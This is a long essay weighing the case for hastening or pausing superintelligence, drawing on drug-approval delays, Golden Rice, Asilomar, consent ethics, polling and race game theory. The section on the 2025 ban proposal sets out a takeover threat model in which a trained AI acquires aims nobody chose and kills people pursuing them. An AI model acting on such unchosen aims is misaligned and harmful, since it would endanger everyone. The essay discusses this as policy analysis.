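Supporters of hastening technology often appeal to medicine. In *Raised in Technophilia*, Yudkowsky cited a source for the claim that slow approval by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the American drug regulator, prevents 5,000 casualties a year and causes at least 20,000 to 120,000. The figures match those in Gieringer's *The Safety and Efficacy of New Drug Approval* (1985), except that Gieringer gave them *per decade*. Yudkowsky seems to have made both figures ten times too large, which doesn't change their ratio. But the 20,000 to 120,000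 are deaths, whereas the 5,000 casualties are mostly disabling injuries.

Dale Gieringer, then a policy consultant at Stanford, estimated the cost of delay in this way:

1. From death statistics and conversations with medical experts, he judged that new drugs had lowered the yearly American death rate by 50 to 102 per 100,000 people between 1950 and 1977.
2. That is an improvement of roughly two to four per 100,000 each year. In a population of about 200 million, each year's new drugs saved some 3,700 to 7,600 lives in every later year.
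3. Bringing all new drugs in a year late would therefore cost 37,000 to 76,000 lives a decade.
4. Approval of important drugs took between 8 and 19 months on average. Scaling the figures to match, and using a lower estimate that leaves out tuberculosis, gives 21,000 to 120,000 lives a decade.

To estimate the benefits, he added up the casualties from known drug disasters between 1950 and 1980. He estimated that if the United States had suffered these disasters at the rate of other developed countries, it might have had another 1,000 deaths and 8,000 injuries, or about 5,000 casualties a decade.

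Gieringer warned that these were rough figures. Doctors often take years to adopt an approved drug, so a later approval date may not postpone every benefit equally. Most of the improvement he measured also came from drugs approved before 1962, when approval was fairly quick. The comparison is also lopsided, because he counted the whole approval time as a harm but counted as a benefit only the harm that American rules prevented beyond what other countries' rules did. A commenter on *Raised in Technophilia* noticed that the figures also omit the worthless remedies that swindlers never try to sell because they know the regulator would reject them.

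Even so, other evidence suggests that delay can cause many deaths. In 1981 the FDA approved timolol for preventing second heart attacks, a use it expected to save 6,500 to 10,000 lives a year. The trial results had come out seven months earlier, so by Gieringer's count at least 4,000 people died because of the review, although doctors could already have prescribed a similar drug. *Quotations*, a collection by advocates of looser drug rules, cites the economist Sam Peltzman at length. He thought delay could easily cause thousands of deaths a year, which is consistent with Gieringer's range divided by ten.

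These losses come from a small minority of drugs. According to the Petrie-Flom Center (2014) at Harvard, independent reviewers judged only 8 per cent of 946 new products in a recent decade to be clinically superior to what doctors already had. A regulator could therefore avoid much of the harm by reviewing the few superior drugs quickly and taking its time over the rest.

### How America escaped thalidomide

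The best-known case for slow approval is thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects in more than 10,000 babies worldwide around 1960. Only 17 of them were in the United States, according to Yudkowsky, because the FDA had postponed its decision. Gieringer estimates that approving the drug might have led to another 10,000 to 19,000 American victims.

Gieringer thinks this success was largely luck. Researchers failed to find the effect in 13 of 22 later animal experiments, so further laboratory tests might well have led to approval. The news from Europe saved American children. He observes that if every other country had been as cautious, the disaster might have happened in the United States instead.

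Americans benefited from waiting because other people went ahead and Americans could learn from what happened to them. No government could learn about superintelligence this way if a failure in any country would kill people around the world.

The thalidomide tragedy is also a weaker argument for later delays than people suppose. The Cato Institute (2024), a libertarian think tank, points out that the FDA had already been responsible for drug safety for more than two decades, and that the main changes to the law after the tragedy concerned whether drugs work. Society recovered from the mistake of using thalidomide and later found that the drug could treat leprosy and some cancers, uses that a permanent ban would have prevented.

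### Golden Rice

Golden Rice is ordinary rice with two added genes that make the grain produce beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A. Vitamin A deficiency blinds up to 500,000 children a year, and about half of them die within twelve months. Scientists had a prototype in 1999.

The agricultural economists Justus Wesseler and David Zilberman estimated the harm to India from a decade without the rice. They assumed that farmers could have started growing it in 2002, and used the pessimistic figures from an earlier study of its likely effects on health. By their estimate, India lost at least 1.4 million life years to the delay, counting years of disability as well as early deaths. For the delay to make sense in their model, the Indian government must have valued the possible harm from the rice at $1.7 billion or more, about 85 times the cost of introducing it. They took this figure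 as a measure of the opponents' power.

The year 2002 is the weak point. The anthropologist Glenn Davis Stone and the rice researcher Dominic Glover found little evidence that activists were to blame for the delay. Stone told Washington University in St. Louis (2016) that in the Philippines, where the leading work took place, the rice had not done well in test plots and its developers had not yet applied for approval. If the rice wasn't ready, caution can't have caused all of the loss.

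Wesseler and Zilberman (2016) said in *Golden Rice*, a reply to critics, that experienced breeders had expected the rice to be ready in 2002. They argued that regulation had slowed the breeding itself, because regulators approve each genetic change separately. This made it too expensive to test many versions at once, so developers had to work on one after another. The argument is plausible, but it doesn't establish how many of the ten years were due to the rules. If three were, the loss was still large, but nearer 400,000 life years than 1.4 million.

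The later history of Golden Rice illustrates Sunstein's objection. In July 2021 the Philippines became the first country to approve the rice for commercial growing. In April 2024 an appeals court revoked the permit over a lack of "full scientific certainty" about its effects, the journalist Jane Bautista reported. The Rio Declaration uses the same phrase to say that a lack of certainty is no excuse for failing to protect the environment. The court wanted proof of safety first, although regulators in Australia, New Zealand, Canada and the United States had judged the rice safe to eat, according to TRT World's *Philippines blocks 'genetically modified rice' production over safety fears*. The Supreme Court was still reviewing the decision in December 2025, the Manila Bulletin (2025) reported.

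### The pause before Asilomar

Scientists have also paused their own work and lost little by it. In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked researchers everywhere to put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which joins genes from different organisms. They feared, for instance, that bacteria carrying genes from tumour viruses could escape and spread cancer. The following February about 140 people met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the work could restart under safeguards that matched the danger, such as sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that couldn't survive outside them. They also agreed that nobody should yet do the riskiest experiments.

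The American government issued formal rules in 1976 and began to relax them within a few years, as evidence grew that the fears had been exaggerated. By 1982 patients could buy human insulin made by modified bacteria. The pause fits the case for option value well because it was short, was meant to answer a clear question, and ended when people had a workable answer.

It is much weaker evidence that the pause prevented a disaster, since most of the experiments were probably safe. The circumstances were also unusually favourable. Only a few laboratories could do the work, and little money was at stake. Researchers could name the organisms that worried them and test the safeguards on harmless bacteria.

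### When nobody recovers

Medicine and Golden Rice suggest that regulators can easily be too cautious. Yudkowsky agreed in 2008 that the silent victims of regulation had outnumbered the visible victims of its absence, but he no longer thought this settled how to handle technologies that could kill everyone. As a young man he had acted as if "Lives could be lost, but not the Future." He had read the science writer Jerry Pournelle's warning that in space, sealing your pressure suit carelessly just once will kill you, but it had made no impression on him.

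Another commenter on the essay replied that a good pressure suit should be very hard to seal carelessly. That is sound engineering, but engineers can test a suit in a vacuum chamber with a rescuer standing by.

A regulator could be far too cautious about every drug for centuries and still do less harm than one reckless decision about superintelligence. At Gieringer's highest figure, slow drug approval would cause 12 million American deaths over a thousand years. A 0.15 per cent chance of killing everyone now alive amounts to about the same number of expected deaths, without counting later generations.

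No historical record could include human extinction, because nobody would be left to write it. However large past dangers were, anyone alive to look back would find that humanity had survived them all. So our survival so far is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. The record still helps us judge how often people have exaggerated the dangers of something new, and the exaggerated fears about recombinant DNA are a good reason to examine frightening predictions closely.

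Sometimes people can check a prediction of extinction without running the risk. Before the first atomic bomb test, in 1945, some physicists worried that the explosion might set the atmosphere on fire. They calculated that any such reaction would lose energy faster than it produced it, and the test went ahead. Nobody has a theory of superintelligent behaviour good enough for a similar calculation. Until someone does, neither Andreessen and Barnett's appeal to aeroplanes nor their opponents' imagined disasters can settle the matter.

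### Bill Joy and relinquishment

Some writers have concluded that people should stop developing certain technologies. Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, argued for this in *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, published in the magazine *Wired* in April 2000. He was worried about genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics. Unlike a nuclear bomb, which explodes once and takes rare materials and a large organisation to build, a virus or a tiny robot could copy itself, and Joy feared that a small group might be able to make one from widely available knowledge. He saw "relinquishment" as the only realistic choice, meaning that people would give up the technologies that are too dangerous and limit the search for certain kinds of knowledge. As a precedent he cited the American decision to abandon biological weapons.

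The inventor Ray Kurzweil, whose predictions had alarmed Joy, replied that he would give up particular capabilities, such as machines that can copy themselves in the wild, but that giving up whole fields would deny people great benefits. Later events support him on the benefits. Oliver Watson and colleagues estimated in 2022 that vaccines against COVID-19 had prevented at least 14 million deaths in their first year, and many of those vaccines depended on genetic engineering. Joy didn't propose to abandon all of genetics, but nobody in 2000 could have said which research the vaccines would need.

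### The call for a ban in 2025

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* makes a narrower proposal than Joy's. Yudkowsky and Soares want an international treaty to stop anyone from building a superintelligence, backed by monitoring of advanced computer chips. They argue that developers grow modern AI rather than design it. Training adjusts billions of numbers until a system performs well, but nobody can tell from those numbers what aims the system has acquired. In their view, a superintelligence would probably have aims that no one chose, and would kill people as a side effect of pursuing them. Safety methods would have to work the first time, because people can practise only on systems too weak to kill them.

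The objection that a ban would cause deaths has little force if superintelligence would kill everyone, as Yudkowsky argues. A patient loses nothing when the government bans an operation that would have killed her. Similarly, the longer lives that a superintelligence could bring count against a ban only if people would survive to enjoy them. A halt would also let most medical research continue, and Yudkowsky said in 2023 that he might make an exception for AI trained only on problems in biology. He also favours research on making people more intelligent, so that they have a better chance of working out how to build superintelligence safely.

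The strength of this answer depends on the risk. If a launch has a probability *P* of killing everyone, delaying it by a year loses at most (1 − *P*) × 62 million lives, since only a successful launch would have saved them. At a risk of 95 per cent, that is about 3 million lives, and the delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by about 0.04 percentage points. At 10 per cent, it is about 56 million, and the delay has to lower the risk by about 0.7 points. (Bostrom's reply that everyone also dies if nobody builds it applies most strongly to a permanent ban.) So people who find Soares and Yudkowsky far too confident can still support a halt, but they need to show that researchers would use the time to lower the risk enough.

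On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, published a *Statement on Superintelligence*. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can do it safely and controllably, and strong public support. The AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio signed it, along with tens of thousands of others. Signatories don't have to believe that disaster is nearly certain or that superintelligence should never be built.

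The first condition applies Wingspread's burden of proof to a single technology whose failure could be final. This is much easier to defend than a general rule, under which a drug regulator who demanded consensus would sacrifice patients to avoid a limited harm. But the condition doesn't specify what evidence would be enough. Experts might never agree about a system that nobody had built, and the prohibition would then become permanent without anyone having decided that it should. Signatories who want only a delay could guard against this by naming the tests in advance, as the scientists at Asilomar matched each kind of experiment to its safeguards, and by funding research that might pass them. Whether governments could enforce the prohibition in the meantime is a separate problem.

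## May anyone take this risk on behalf of everyone?

The *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for strong public support, as well as scientific consensus on safety, before anyone builds superintelligence. The demand for public support makes sense only if people exposed to a danger should have some say over it, however good the odds are. Most arguments about hastening concern how good the outcomes would be on average, but an act with good expected results can still wrong someone.

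Suppose a launch has a 10 per cent chance of killing everyone and a 90 per cent chance of curing ageing. On Bostrom's figures, it would raise people's average remaining life from 40 years to 1,260 (0.9 × 1,400). Many specialists take a risk of that size seriously. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) cites a 2023 survey of researchers from leading AI conferences, in which 38 per cent saw at least a 10 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task.

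Bostrom compares humanity to a heart patient. A surgeon who could offer a dying patient these odds should probably recommend the operation, but may not operate if the patient refuses. Nobody has asked humanity whether it accepts the risk. Doctors do sometimes operate without permission when a patient is unconscious and would die before waking, because they can't ask and can presume that almost anyone would agree. A company launching a superintelligence could ask people first, and it can't presume that almost all of them would agree.

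Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, imagines a taxi driver who offers to jump an opening drawbridge. The jump would save five minutes but carry a 1 per cent chance of killing the whole family in the back seat. Any sane passenger would decline, but the driver at least asks. Häggström thinks that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has asked few or none of the eight billion people whose lives he may be risking. The possible benefits of advanced AI, such as a cure for ageing, are worth far more than five minutes, so the story supports the claim that developers should ask more strongly than the claim that people should refuse.

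### A right not to be put at risk

One explanation of the surgeon's duty is that people have a right not to have their lives endangered without their permission. Taken strictly, this right would forbid driving, because every driver slightly endangers pedestrians who never agreed to it. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson therefore argues that people may impose a risk on someone if it is part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. Driving can qualify even though road accidents kill about 40,000 Americans a year, or roughly one in 8,500, because most people both create the danger and benefit from the roads.

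The launch would expose each person to 850 times that yearly risk, all at once. It might still benefit nearly everyone, if life expectancy is the right measure. But it would be hard to call fair, because a few companies would create the danger and their owners would collect much of the profit, while a farmer in Malawi imposes no comparable risk on them.

If everyone has a right to refuse, eight billion people each hold a veto. Häggström concedes that this would in effect prohibit any project that affects many people, including much of the technology that has made us rich. He cites Hansson's point that anything less than a veto isn't really informed consent, because individuals can't opt out. Häggström therefore asks for democratic consent instead, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it. In a 2026 reply to Bostrom, he wanted the approval of a solid majority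 of the world's population.

A vote would be much better than nothing, but it isn't the same as each person's agreement. If 60 per cent of a village voted to make everyone play Russian roulette for a large prize, the other 40 per cent would have good reason to object. Governments impose some risks by majority, such as those from nuclear power stations, but these risks are usually tiny and people who dislike them can move away.

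US national elections would also leave out most of the people at risk, since Americans are only about 4 per cent of the world's population. Children make up nearly a third of it, have the most years to lose and can't vote. Parents may rightly agree to a dangerous operation for a child who would otherwise die within months, but few would accept a 10 per cent risk of death for a healthy five-year-old who could wait for a safer operation.

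Lawyers have begun to make a related argument from human rights. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) treats the danger of extinction as a right-to-life issue, from which the other rights follow, and argues that governments have an international obligation to regulate AI. It also accepts that human rights law permits the use of AI and may sometimes favour it, for example to contain disease outbreaks. The right to life therefore supports both safety rules and access to cures, so lawyers would still have to decide how much risk is too much.

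### What each person could reasonably reject

Contractualists answer this question by considering the objections that individuals could make. According to the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, an act is wrong if it breaks rules that nobody could reasonably reject. Each person's objection counts separately, so small gains to a crowd can't add up to outweigh a terrible loss to one person.

Elizabeth Finneron-Burns applied this theory to extinction in *What's wrong with human extinction?* (2017). She considers four reasons why extinction might be wrong: it would prevent millions of people from being born, end rational life and civilisation, cause existing people pain or death, and cause psychological trauma. She argues that contractualists can accept only the last two. On this view, a failed launch would wrong the eight billion people it killed, but it would not wrong the people who would never be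 born. If everyone freely and happily chose to have no children, extinction might wrong nobody.

Beard and Kaczmarek (2019), in *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*, challenge Finneron-Burns's assumptions about merely possible people. Parfit held that coming into existence can be good for a person even though never existing would not have been worse for them. Someone who agrees could argue that possible people have a claim to exist, perhaps weaker than our claim not to be killed, which would strengthen the case against a dangerous launch.

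Contractualists disagree about whether to judge a rule by people's prospects beforehand or by what happens to them. For example, a vaccine might spare a million children a week of fever but kill one of them. Beforehand, each child faces a one-in-a-million risk of death and has a good chance of avoiding the fever, so parents might reasonably accept the vaccine. Afterwards, one child is dead, and no other child gained anything nearly as important. The philosopher Johann Frick defends judging by prospects, partly because the alternative would forbid many risks that seem acceptable.

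Judged by people's prospects, launching does well if the only alternative is never to launch. Even a newborn could expect 1,260 years of life instead of 73. But people's interests conflict if waiting is possible. Suppose five years of work would halve the risk to 5 per cent. A healthy twenty-year-old in a rich country will almost certainly live that long, so launching now instead of waiting would shorten her expected life by about 70 years. A cancer patient with six months left would lose nearly all his 1,260 expected years if people waited. His objection to waiting is about 18 times as strong as hers to launching now, so a contractualist who compares only the strongest objections would have to favour launching now.

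Because somebody is always about to die, that reasoning would favour launching at a 10 per cent risk even if one more week of work would remove the danger completely. The mistake is probably to measure objections only in expected years. If the launch fails, the twenty-year-old loses the life she already had because of people who never asked her. The patient, if people wait, misses twelve extra centuries that nobody yet knows how to provide safely. That is a great loss, but it probably doesn't give him a complaint many times stronger than hers.

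Judging by what happens leads to other difficulties. The launch has a 90 per cent chance of leaving no victims and a 10 per cent chance of leaving eight billion. If contractualists ignore the odds, a one-in-a-billion chance of extinction is as objectionable as one in ten. Jonas's rule had the same fault. If they discount each complaint by its probability, the launch looks better than a cure that would kill a random tenth of humanity, because the cure's 820 million victims are certain. Yet each person faces the same 10 per cent risk in both cases, and only the launch could end humanity. A contractualist who gives no weight to future generations will find it hard to explain why the possible end of humanity makes the launch worse.

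### Killing the people you hope to save

The distinction between doing and allowing harm, which weakens the comparison of delay with murder, also makes delay easier to justify. If all deaths count equally, a one-year delay must lower a 10 per cent risk by about 0.7 percentage points to be justified. If killing is ten times as bad as letting die, a reduction of 0.07 points is enough.

However, nobody thinks a surgeon should treat a death on the operating table as ten times worse than a death from the disease. The patient who runs the risk also stands to gain, and has agreed to the operation. Nearly everyone would also run the risk of a launch and stand to gain from it, but only some would agree to it. The distinction between killing and letting die therefore matters much more for people who would refuse the gamble than for those who would gladly take it.

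### What the dying can claim

Supporters of hastening the technology can argue that a pause also requires consent. Nobody has asked cancer patients whether they agree to a pause, though it may deprive them of their only chance of survival.

This is a serious objection, but a launch needs permission more than a pause does, because we normally need people's permission to endanger them but not to leave them as they are. A government that forces developers to wait when they are willing to proceed still owes a justification to them and to the patients they hoped to help.

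The dying have a strong claim to help and a right to risk their own lives, but not to risk everyone else's. Some countries let terminally ill patients try drugs that have not completed trials, on the grounds that they have little to lose and may decide for themselves. If such a drug could start a deadly epidemic, the patient's consent would not be enough.

Their claim still affects how long a pause should last and what governments should do during it. When officials slaughter healthy cattle to stop an epidemic, they usually compensate the farmers, who have lost their animals for other people's safety. Patients who lose a chance of a cure for the same reason deserve something in return. Governments could spend much more on research on ageing, offer early access to new treatments, and let developers continue with AI systems that work only on biology. The longer the pause lasts, the more the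 dying give up, and the better the evidence should be that researchers are using the time well.

### Who gains from an early launch

In his 2026 paper, Bostrom argues that old and sick people should want an earlier launch than others do, because they are less likely to survive a delay. He says the same of poor people and others whose lives are hard, because they have less to lose if a launch fails and more to gain if it succeeds.

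Suppose the risk of launching is 10 per cent now and will be 9 per cent in a year. An eighty-year-old in a rich country has about a 5 per cent chance of dying within the year, so waiting lowers her chance of living to see a successful launch from 90 per cent to about 86. A healthy twenty-year-old has less than a 0.1 per cent chance of dying in that time, so waiting raises his chance to almost 91. In a group of one eighty-year-old and nine twenty-year-olds, waiting raises the average chance.

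Prioritarians think that a benefit matters more the worse off the recipient is. If the eighty-year-old is worse off because she will soon die, and a prioritarian counts her interests three times as heavily as each of the others', her loss outweighs their gains and the group should launch now. Bostrom concludes that giving priority to the worse off shortens the best timetable. In response to the objection that poor countries have younger populations, which might be able to wait, he finds that people there still have fewer years left on average than people in rich countries, because they die younger.

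This depends on who counts as worse off. Bostrom considers three ways of ranking people by age and lifespan:

- By years left, the old are worse off, and priority for them favours an earlier launch.
- By years already lived, the young are worse off, which favours a later one. Bostrom rejects this measure. He imagines a ten-year-old and a twenty-year-old who will both die at 30 unless they get a drug that would let them live to 50. There is only one dose, and he doesn't think the younger child has a stronger claim to it.
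- By total lifespan, people of around 80 probably do worst in rich countries, because the young can expect decades of medical progress and the very old have already lived longer. Again, this favours an earlier launch. He leaves open what it implies in poor countries, where many infants die.

In these rankings, Bostrom considers how people would fare *without* superintelligence. If a launch fails, an eighty-year-old will have lived 80 years and a five-year-old only five. Someone who gives priority to those whose lives turn out worst should therefore worry most about the children a failed launch would kill, which favours waiting.

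The "full cup" view, that about seventy years make a complete life, lengthens the timetable for a similar reason. On this view a successful launch is worth less, because people gain little from the centuries it would add. Priority shifts to the young, who haven't yet had their seventy years and whose interests favour waiting. They also have much more to lose. A 10 per cent risk of death takes an average of five years from a twenty-year-old who would otherwise reach seventy, whereas an eighty-year-old has already had a complete life.

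Bostrom rejects the full-cup view, but his argument for speed also requires the benefits to reach the worse off quickly. Effective combinations of HIV drugs became available in rich countries in 1996, but at the end of 2003 only about 100,000 people in sub-Saharan Africa were receiving treatment, a small fraction of those who needed it. If a cure for ageing spread as slowly, many of the poor people whom the hurry was meant to help would die before it reached them, despite having faced the same risk of extinction as everyone else.

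### What people say they want

On 24–28 September 2026, the Associated Press-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research asked Americans about the pace of AI development. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), 64 per cent said it was too fast, 8 per cent too slow and 27 per cent about right. In February, Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) had reported 63 per cent for "too quickly", 2 per cent for "too slowly", 19 per cent for "about the right pace" and 16 per cent for "not sure". The "not sure" option may have attracted people who would otherwise have chosen "too slowly" or "about the right pace", though opinion could also have changed between the polls.

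Wording affects answers more when pollsters ask what to do. In December 2025 a poll asked 1,001 registered voters to choose between careful development to manage risks and rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China. Eight in ten chose careful development, according to Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development*. Support was lower in September 2026, when Politico asked 2,064 adults about a pause. Blaze Media's *Poll* (2026) reports that 48 per cent favoured pausing, 31 per cent favoured continuing and 22 per cent were undecided. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) likewise reported that Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it.

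Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found 73 per cent concerned about a potential threat to human survival, but people can be concerned about a danger and still think the risk worth taking. A survey of 2,000 adults for the Future of Life Institute came closer to asking people to weigh extinction against a cure for ageing. In Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), 58 per cent called ending disease, ageing and death a good reason to develop superhuman AI, and 66 per cent called possible extinction a good reason not to. Asked what should happen, 64 per cent wanted developers either never to build it or to build it only after confirming that they could control it and make it safe. Only 16 per cent favoured normal business development or the greatest possible speed. The institute campaigns for a prohibition, but the questionnaire described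 both the benefits and the risks.

Bryson Gillette gave no probabilities, so we can't tell from the answers how much risk people would accept. Visitors to a web page called *should we build asi* can vote on a 90 per cent chance of utopia and a 10 per cent chance of extinction, but these visitors are unlikely to be typical. Pollsters seem never to have asked a representative sample this question. A good survey would vary the risk, perhaps from one in a million to one in ten, and let people choose to wait for better odds.

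Some people have named the highest risk they would accept. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson said in 2023 that he would accept 2 per cent, because AI might save humanity from other dangers, and called this his "Faust parameter". Häggström warns against applying such a limit to each new model separately. If each release carried a 2 per cent risk, extinction would be more likely than survival after 35 releases.

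Bostrom's argument suggests that the old would be keener on speed than the young if people answered polls purely out of self-interest. The evidence is mixed. *Poll Finds 64 Percent Of Americans Say AI Is Developing Too Fast* (Pointer, 2026) reports that 70 per cent of people under 30 and 60 per cent of those aged 60 and over held that view in the AP-NORC poll. But YouGov (2026) found that 28 per cent of adults under 45 were content with the pace, compared with 18 per cent of older people. *Americans Want Companies to Pump the Brakes on AI* (The Daily Beast, 2025) describes another poll, in which 91 per cent of baby boomers and 74 per cent of Generation Z wanted companies to get AI right even if that meant slower progress. Bostrom notes that stated preferences may not match people's interests, because people disagree about the danger and may care about their grandchildren. Still, most old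 people aren't asking for AI to be hastened for their sake.

Guessing what others would want is also unreliable. The study of hospital patients that Bostrom cites against the full-cup view also questioned the people who would make decisions for them. These people consistently underestimated how unwilling the patients were to accept a shorter life in exchange for better health, even though they usually knew the patient well. A company would be guessing for eight billion people, nearly all of them strangers.

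Polls can therefore undermine a developer's claim that people would surely agree if asked. They can't establish how dangerous a launch is, and a few thousand Americans can't speak for people in India or Nigeria. Even a large vote in favour wouldn't settle whether the majority may risk the lives of those who voted against. That depends partly on the size of the risk. If it were one in a million, objectors would be much like people living under a flight path they never agreed to, but if it were one in ten, they could fairly say that others were gambling with their lives.

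## Does it matter that someone else will build it anyway?

A company accused of gambling with other people's lives can answer that if it stopped, a rival would take the same gamble a few months later. No single person or company decides when superintelligence will arrive. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Amodei believes that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. If he is right, the leading company could delay superintelligence by months at most by stopping alone. Bostrom's and Binder's models, by contrast, assume that humanity can choose the launch date.

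If someone else will build the technology anyway, that changes some people's duties more than others'. A researcher who quits hardly affects when the technology arrives, because the company will hire the next-best candidate. A company can change the date by roughly the length of its lead over competitors, and it still decides how carefully to build its own system and whether to launch it. A government can stop every company on its territory at once, so it can't excuse one of them on the grounds that another would step in. It can make that argument only about other countries, and it can negotiate with them.

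### The replacement argument

"Someone else will do it anyway" is a poor defence by itself. A burglar can't excuse himself by pointing out that another burglar was coming up the path. The serious version of the argument claims that taking part makes everyone safer:

1. A less careful rival will launch a superintelligence at nearly the same time whatever we do.
2. Our system would be less likely than the rival's to cause a catastrophe.
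3. If we take part, we have a fair chance of launching first.
4. Our taking part won't make the rival hurry or cut corners.
5. So our taking part reduces the total risk.

Let *r* be the risk if the rival launches first, *c* the risk if the careful developer does, and *s* the chance that the careful developer wins. The risk is *r* if the careful developer stays out and *s* × *c* + (1 − *s*) × *r* if it takes part. With *r* at 30 per cent, *c* at 20 per cent and *s* at 50 per cent, taking part reduces the risk from 30 per cent to 25 per cent.

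The fourth premise is the easiest to doubt, because a new competitor brings money and ideas into the field and gives the others a reason to hurry. Suppose safety work reduces both risks by a tenth each year, and the careful developer's entry brings the launch forward by three years. The risks are then 41 and 27 per cent, and the average is 34, which is worse than if the careful developer had stayed out. In this example, the benefit of its care disappears once its entry brings the launch forward by about 21 months.

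The first premise can also be false. Companies that are behind learn from the leader, partly by training their models on the leader's outputs, so they may slow down if it does. A rival six months behind today might take more than six months to catch up if the leader stopped. *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) suggests that an American slowdown might slow China too.

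Even if all the premises are true, some people would refuse to take part. In 1973 the philosopher Bernard Williams imagined George, an unemployed chemist who is offered a job developing chemical weapons. George hates the idea, but if he refuses, the job will go to a man who will do it with more zeal. Williams thought that judging the choice only by its results ignores the special responsibility each of us has for what we do. That may justify George's refusal, but refusing becomes harder to defend the more good he could do by accepting. If he could secretly prevent a weapon that would kill millions, many people would want him to take the job.

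### Legg's objection

*The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, Yudkowsky's 2008 essay on why he had stopped wanting to hurry, prompted an early exchange on this subject in its comments. Shane Legg, who co-founded the AI company DeepMind two years later, understood Yudkowsky's plan as solving the safety problem extremely thoroughly and only then building a powerful AI. Legg thought this was risky because researchers without a concrete design would probably miss important things. He also expected solving safety to take longer than building the first powerful AI, so anyone who did the safety work first would probably not be the first to build one.

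Another commenter replied that there is no point in getting somewhere faster unless you know that your plan leads to a good outcome. The commenter argued that beating other developers matters only if you can offer something better, and that a developer who leaves out safety is "just working for destruction". In the essay, Yudkowsky suspected that AI researchers found it easy to imagine a rival beating them and hard to imagine their own mistake killing six billion people. He had realised that he was not "being graded on a curve" and that even the best available project could kill everyone.

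The commenter was right that arriving first has no value in itself, but asked for too much certainty. By the formula above, arriving first helps whenever *c* is lower than *r*, even if *c* is far from zero. If the rival's system were 99 per cent likely to kill everyone and the careful developer's 95 per cent likely, a win for the careful developer would raise humanity's chance of survival from 1 per cent to 5. That improvement is real but tiny compared with stopping both projects. The replacement argument is most persuasive to people who have already ruled out stopping both.

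Legg's point about concrete designs has held up well, since researchers now learn a lot by experimenting on real models. A third commenter suggested that one group's safety method might be combined with another group's powerful AI. If so, safety researchers don't have to be the first to build powerful AI, provided that whoever is first is willing and able to use their results.

### Why two cautious developers might race

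Suppose developers A and B can each hurry or wait an extra year to work on safety. The risk that everyone dies is 10 per cent if both wait, 25 per cent if only one hurries and 30 per cent if both do. Each developer scores the outcome at 0 if everyone dies. If everyone survives, it scores the outcome at 100 if it launched first and 50 if its rival did. A developer that hurries alone is sure to launch first; otherwise, each is equally likely to do so.

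| | B waits | B hurries |
|---|---|---|
| **A waits** | A 67.5, B 67.5 | A 37.5, B 75 |
| **A hurries** | A 75, B 37.5 | A 52.5, B 52.5 |

A does better by hurrying whether B waits (75 instead of 67.5) or hurries (52.5 instead of 37.5). B can reason in the same way, so both hurry. The result is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each scores less than if both had waited and the risk is three times as high.

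The result depends on how much each side minds losing. If A and B scored a safe launch by the rival at 80, each would get 81 when both waited and only 75 by hurrying alone, so neither would want to hurry unless it expected the other to. If they thought a safe launch by the rival was as bad as extinction, each would get only 45 when both waited but could still get 75 by hurrying alone.

A preprint from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, described in The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, analyses a similar race. It has four possible outcomes: both sides pause, both race, both want to pause but fear that the other won't, or the leader pauses while the trailing side sprints to catch up. The outcome depends on the size of the leader's lead, the winner's advantage, the harm from losing control, and the uncertainty about whether there is a prize at all. *Who gets to set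 AI's speed?* points out that President Trump's remark "Whoever wins AI, wins" puts the winner's advantage at its maximum, which leaves the least room for agreement.

### When promises can be checked

In the first table, a promise to wait changes nothing, because each developer would still gain by breaking it. Inspection can remove that gain. Suppose that inspectors catch cheating in time with probability *d*, and that the other developer then hurries too. Cheating is worth *d* × 52.5 + (1 − *d*) × 75, which is less than the 67.5 for waiting if *d* is above one-third, so even mediocre inspection might be enough. But inspection has to be better when the two sides fear each other more. If each thinks the other's victory would be as bad as extinction, inspectors have to catch at least three cheats in four.

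Arms treaties have usually covered what each side could check. The 1963 test ban applied to nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which other countries could detect from a distance, but not to tests underground. Later treaties capped missiles, which countries could count by satellite. The New Indian Express argues that nobody can measure how fast AI improves itself, because from outside, a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same as one answering users' questions. Gan is more hopeful that outsiders can recognise training. Inspectors inside the companies would see much more, and in September 2026 Amodei promised outside evaluators continuing access to Anthropic, much like the access employees have.

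Governments are further behind. The United States and China began a dialogue on AI in September 2026, according to the Center for AI Safety, and Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, according to *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (Voice of America, 2026) noted that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement.

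None of this limits how fast either country develops AI, or gives inspectors anything to check. Talking may still help. In the Leuven model, the trailing side stops sprinting if it becomes more afraid of a catastrophe, but not if it has fewer chips. Exchanging information about accidents could increase that fear.

### Amodei's two positions

Amodei's January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology* is about the dangers of AI, including loss of control, misuse and the concentration of power. As Mowshowitz noted in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei still argued that development had to continue because others would go ahead regardless.

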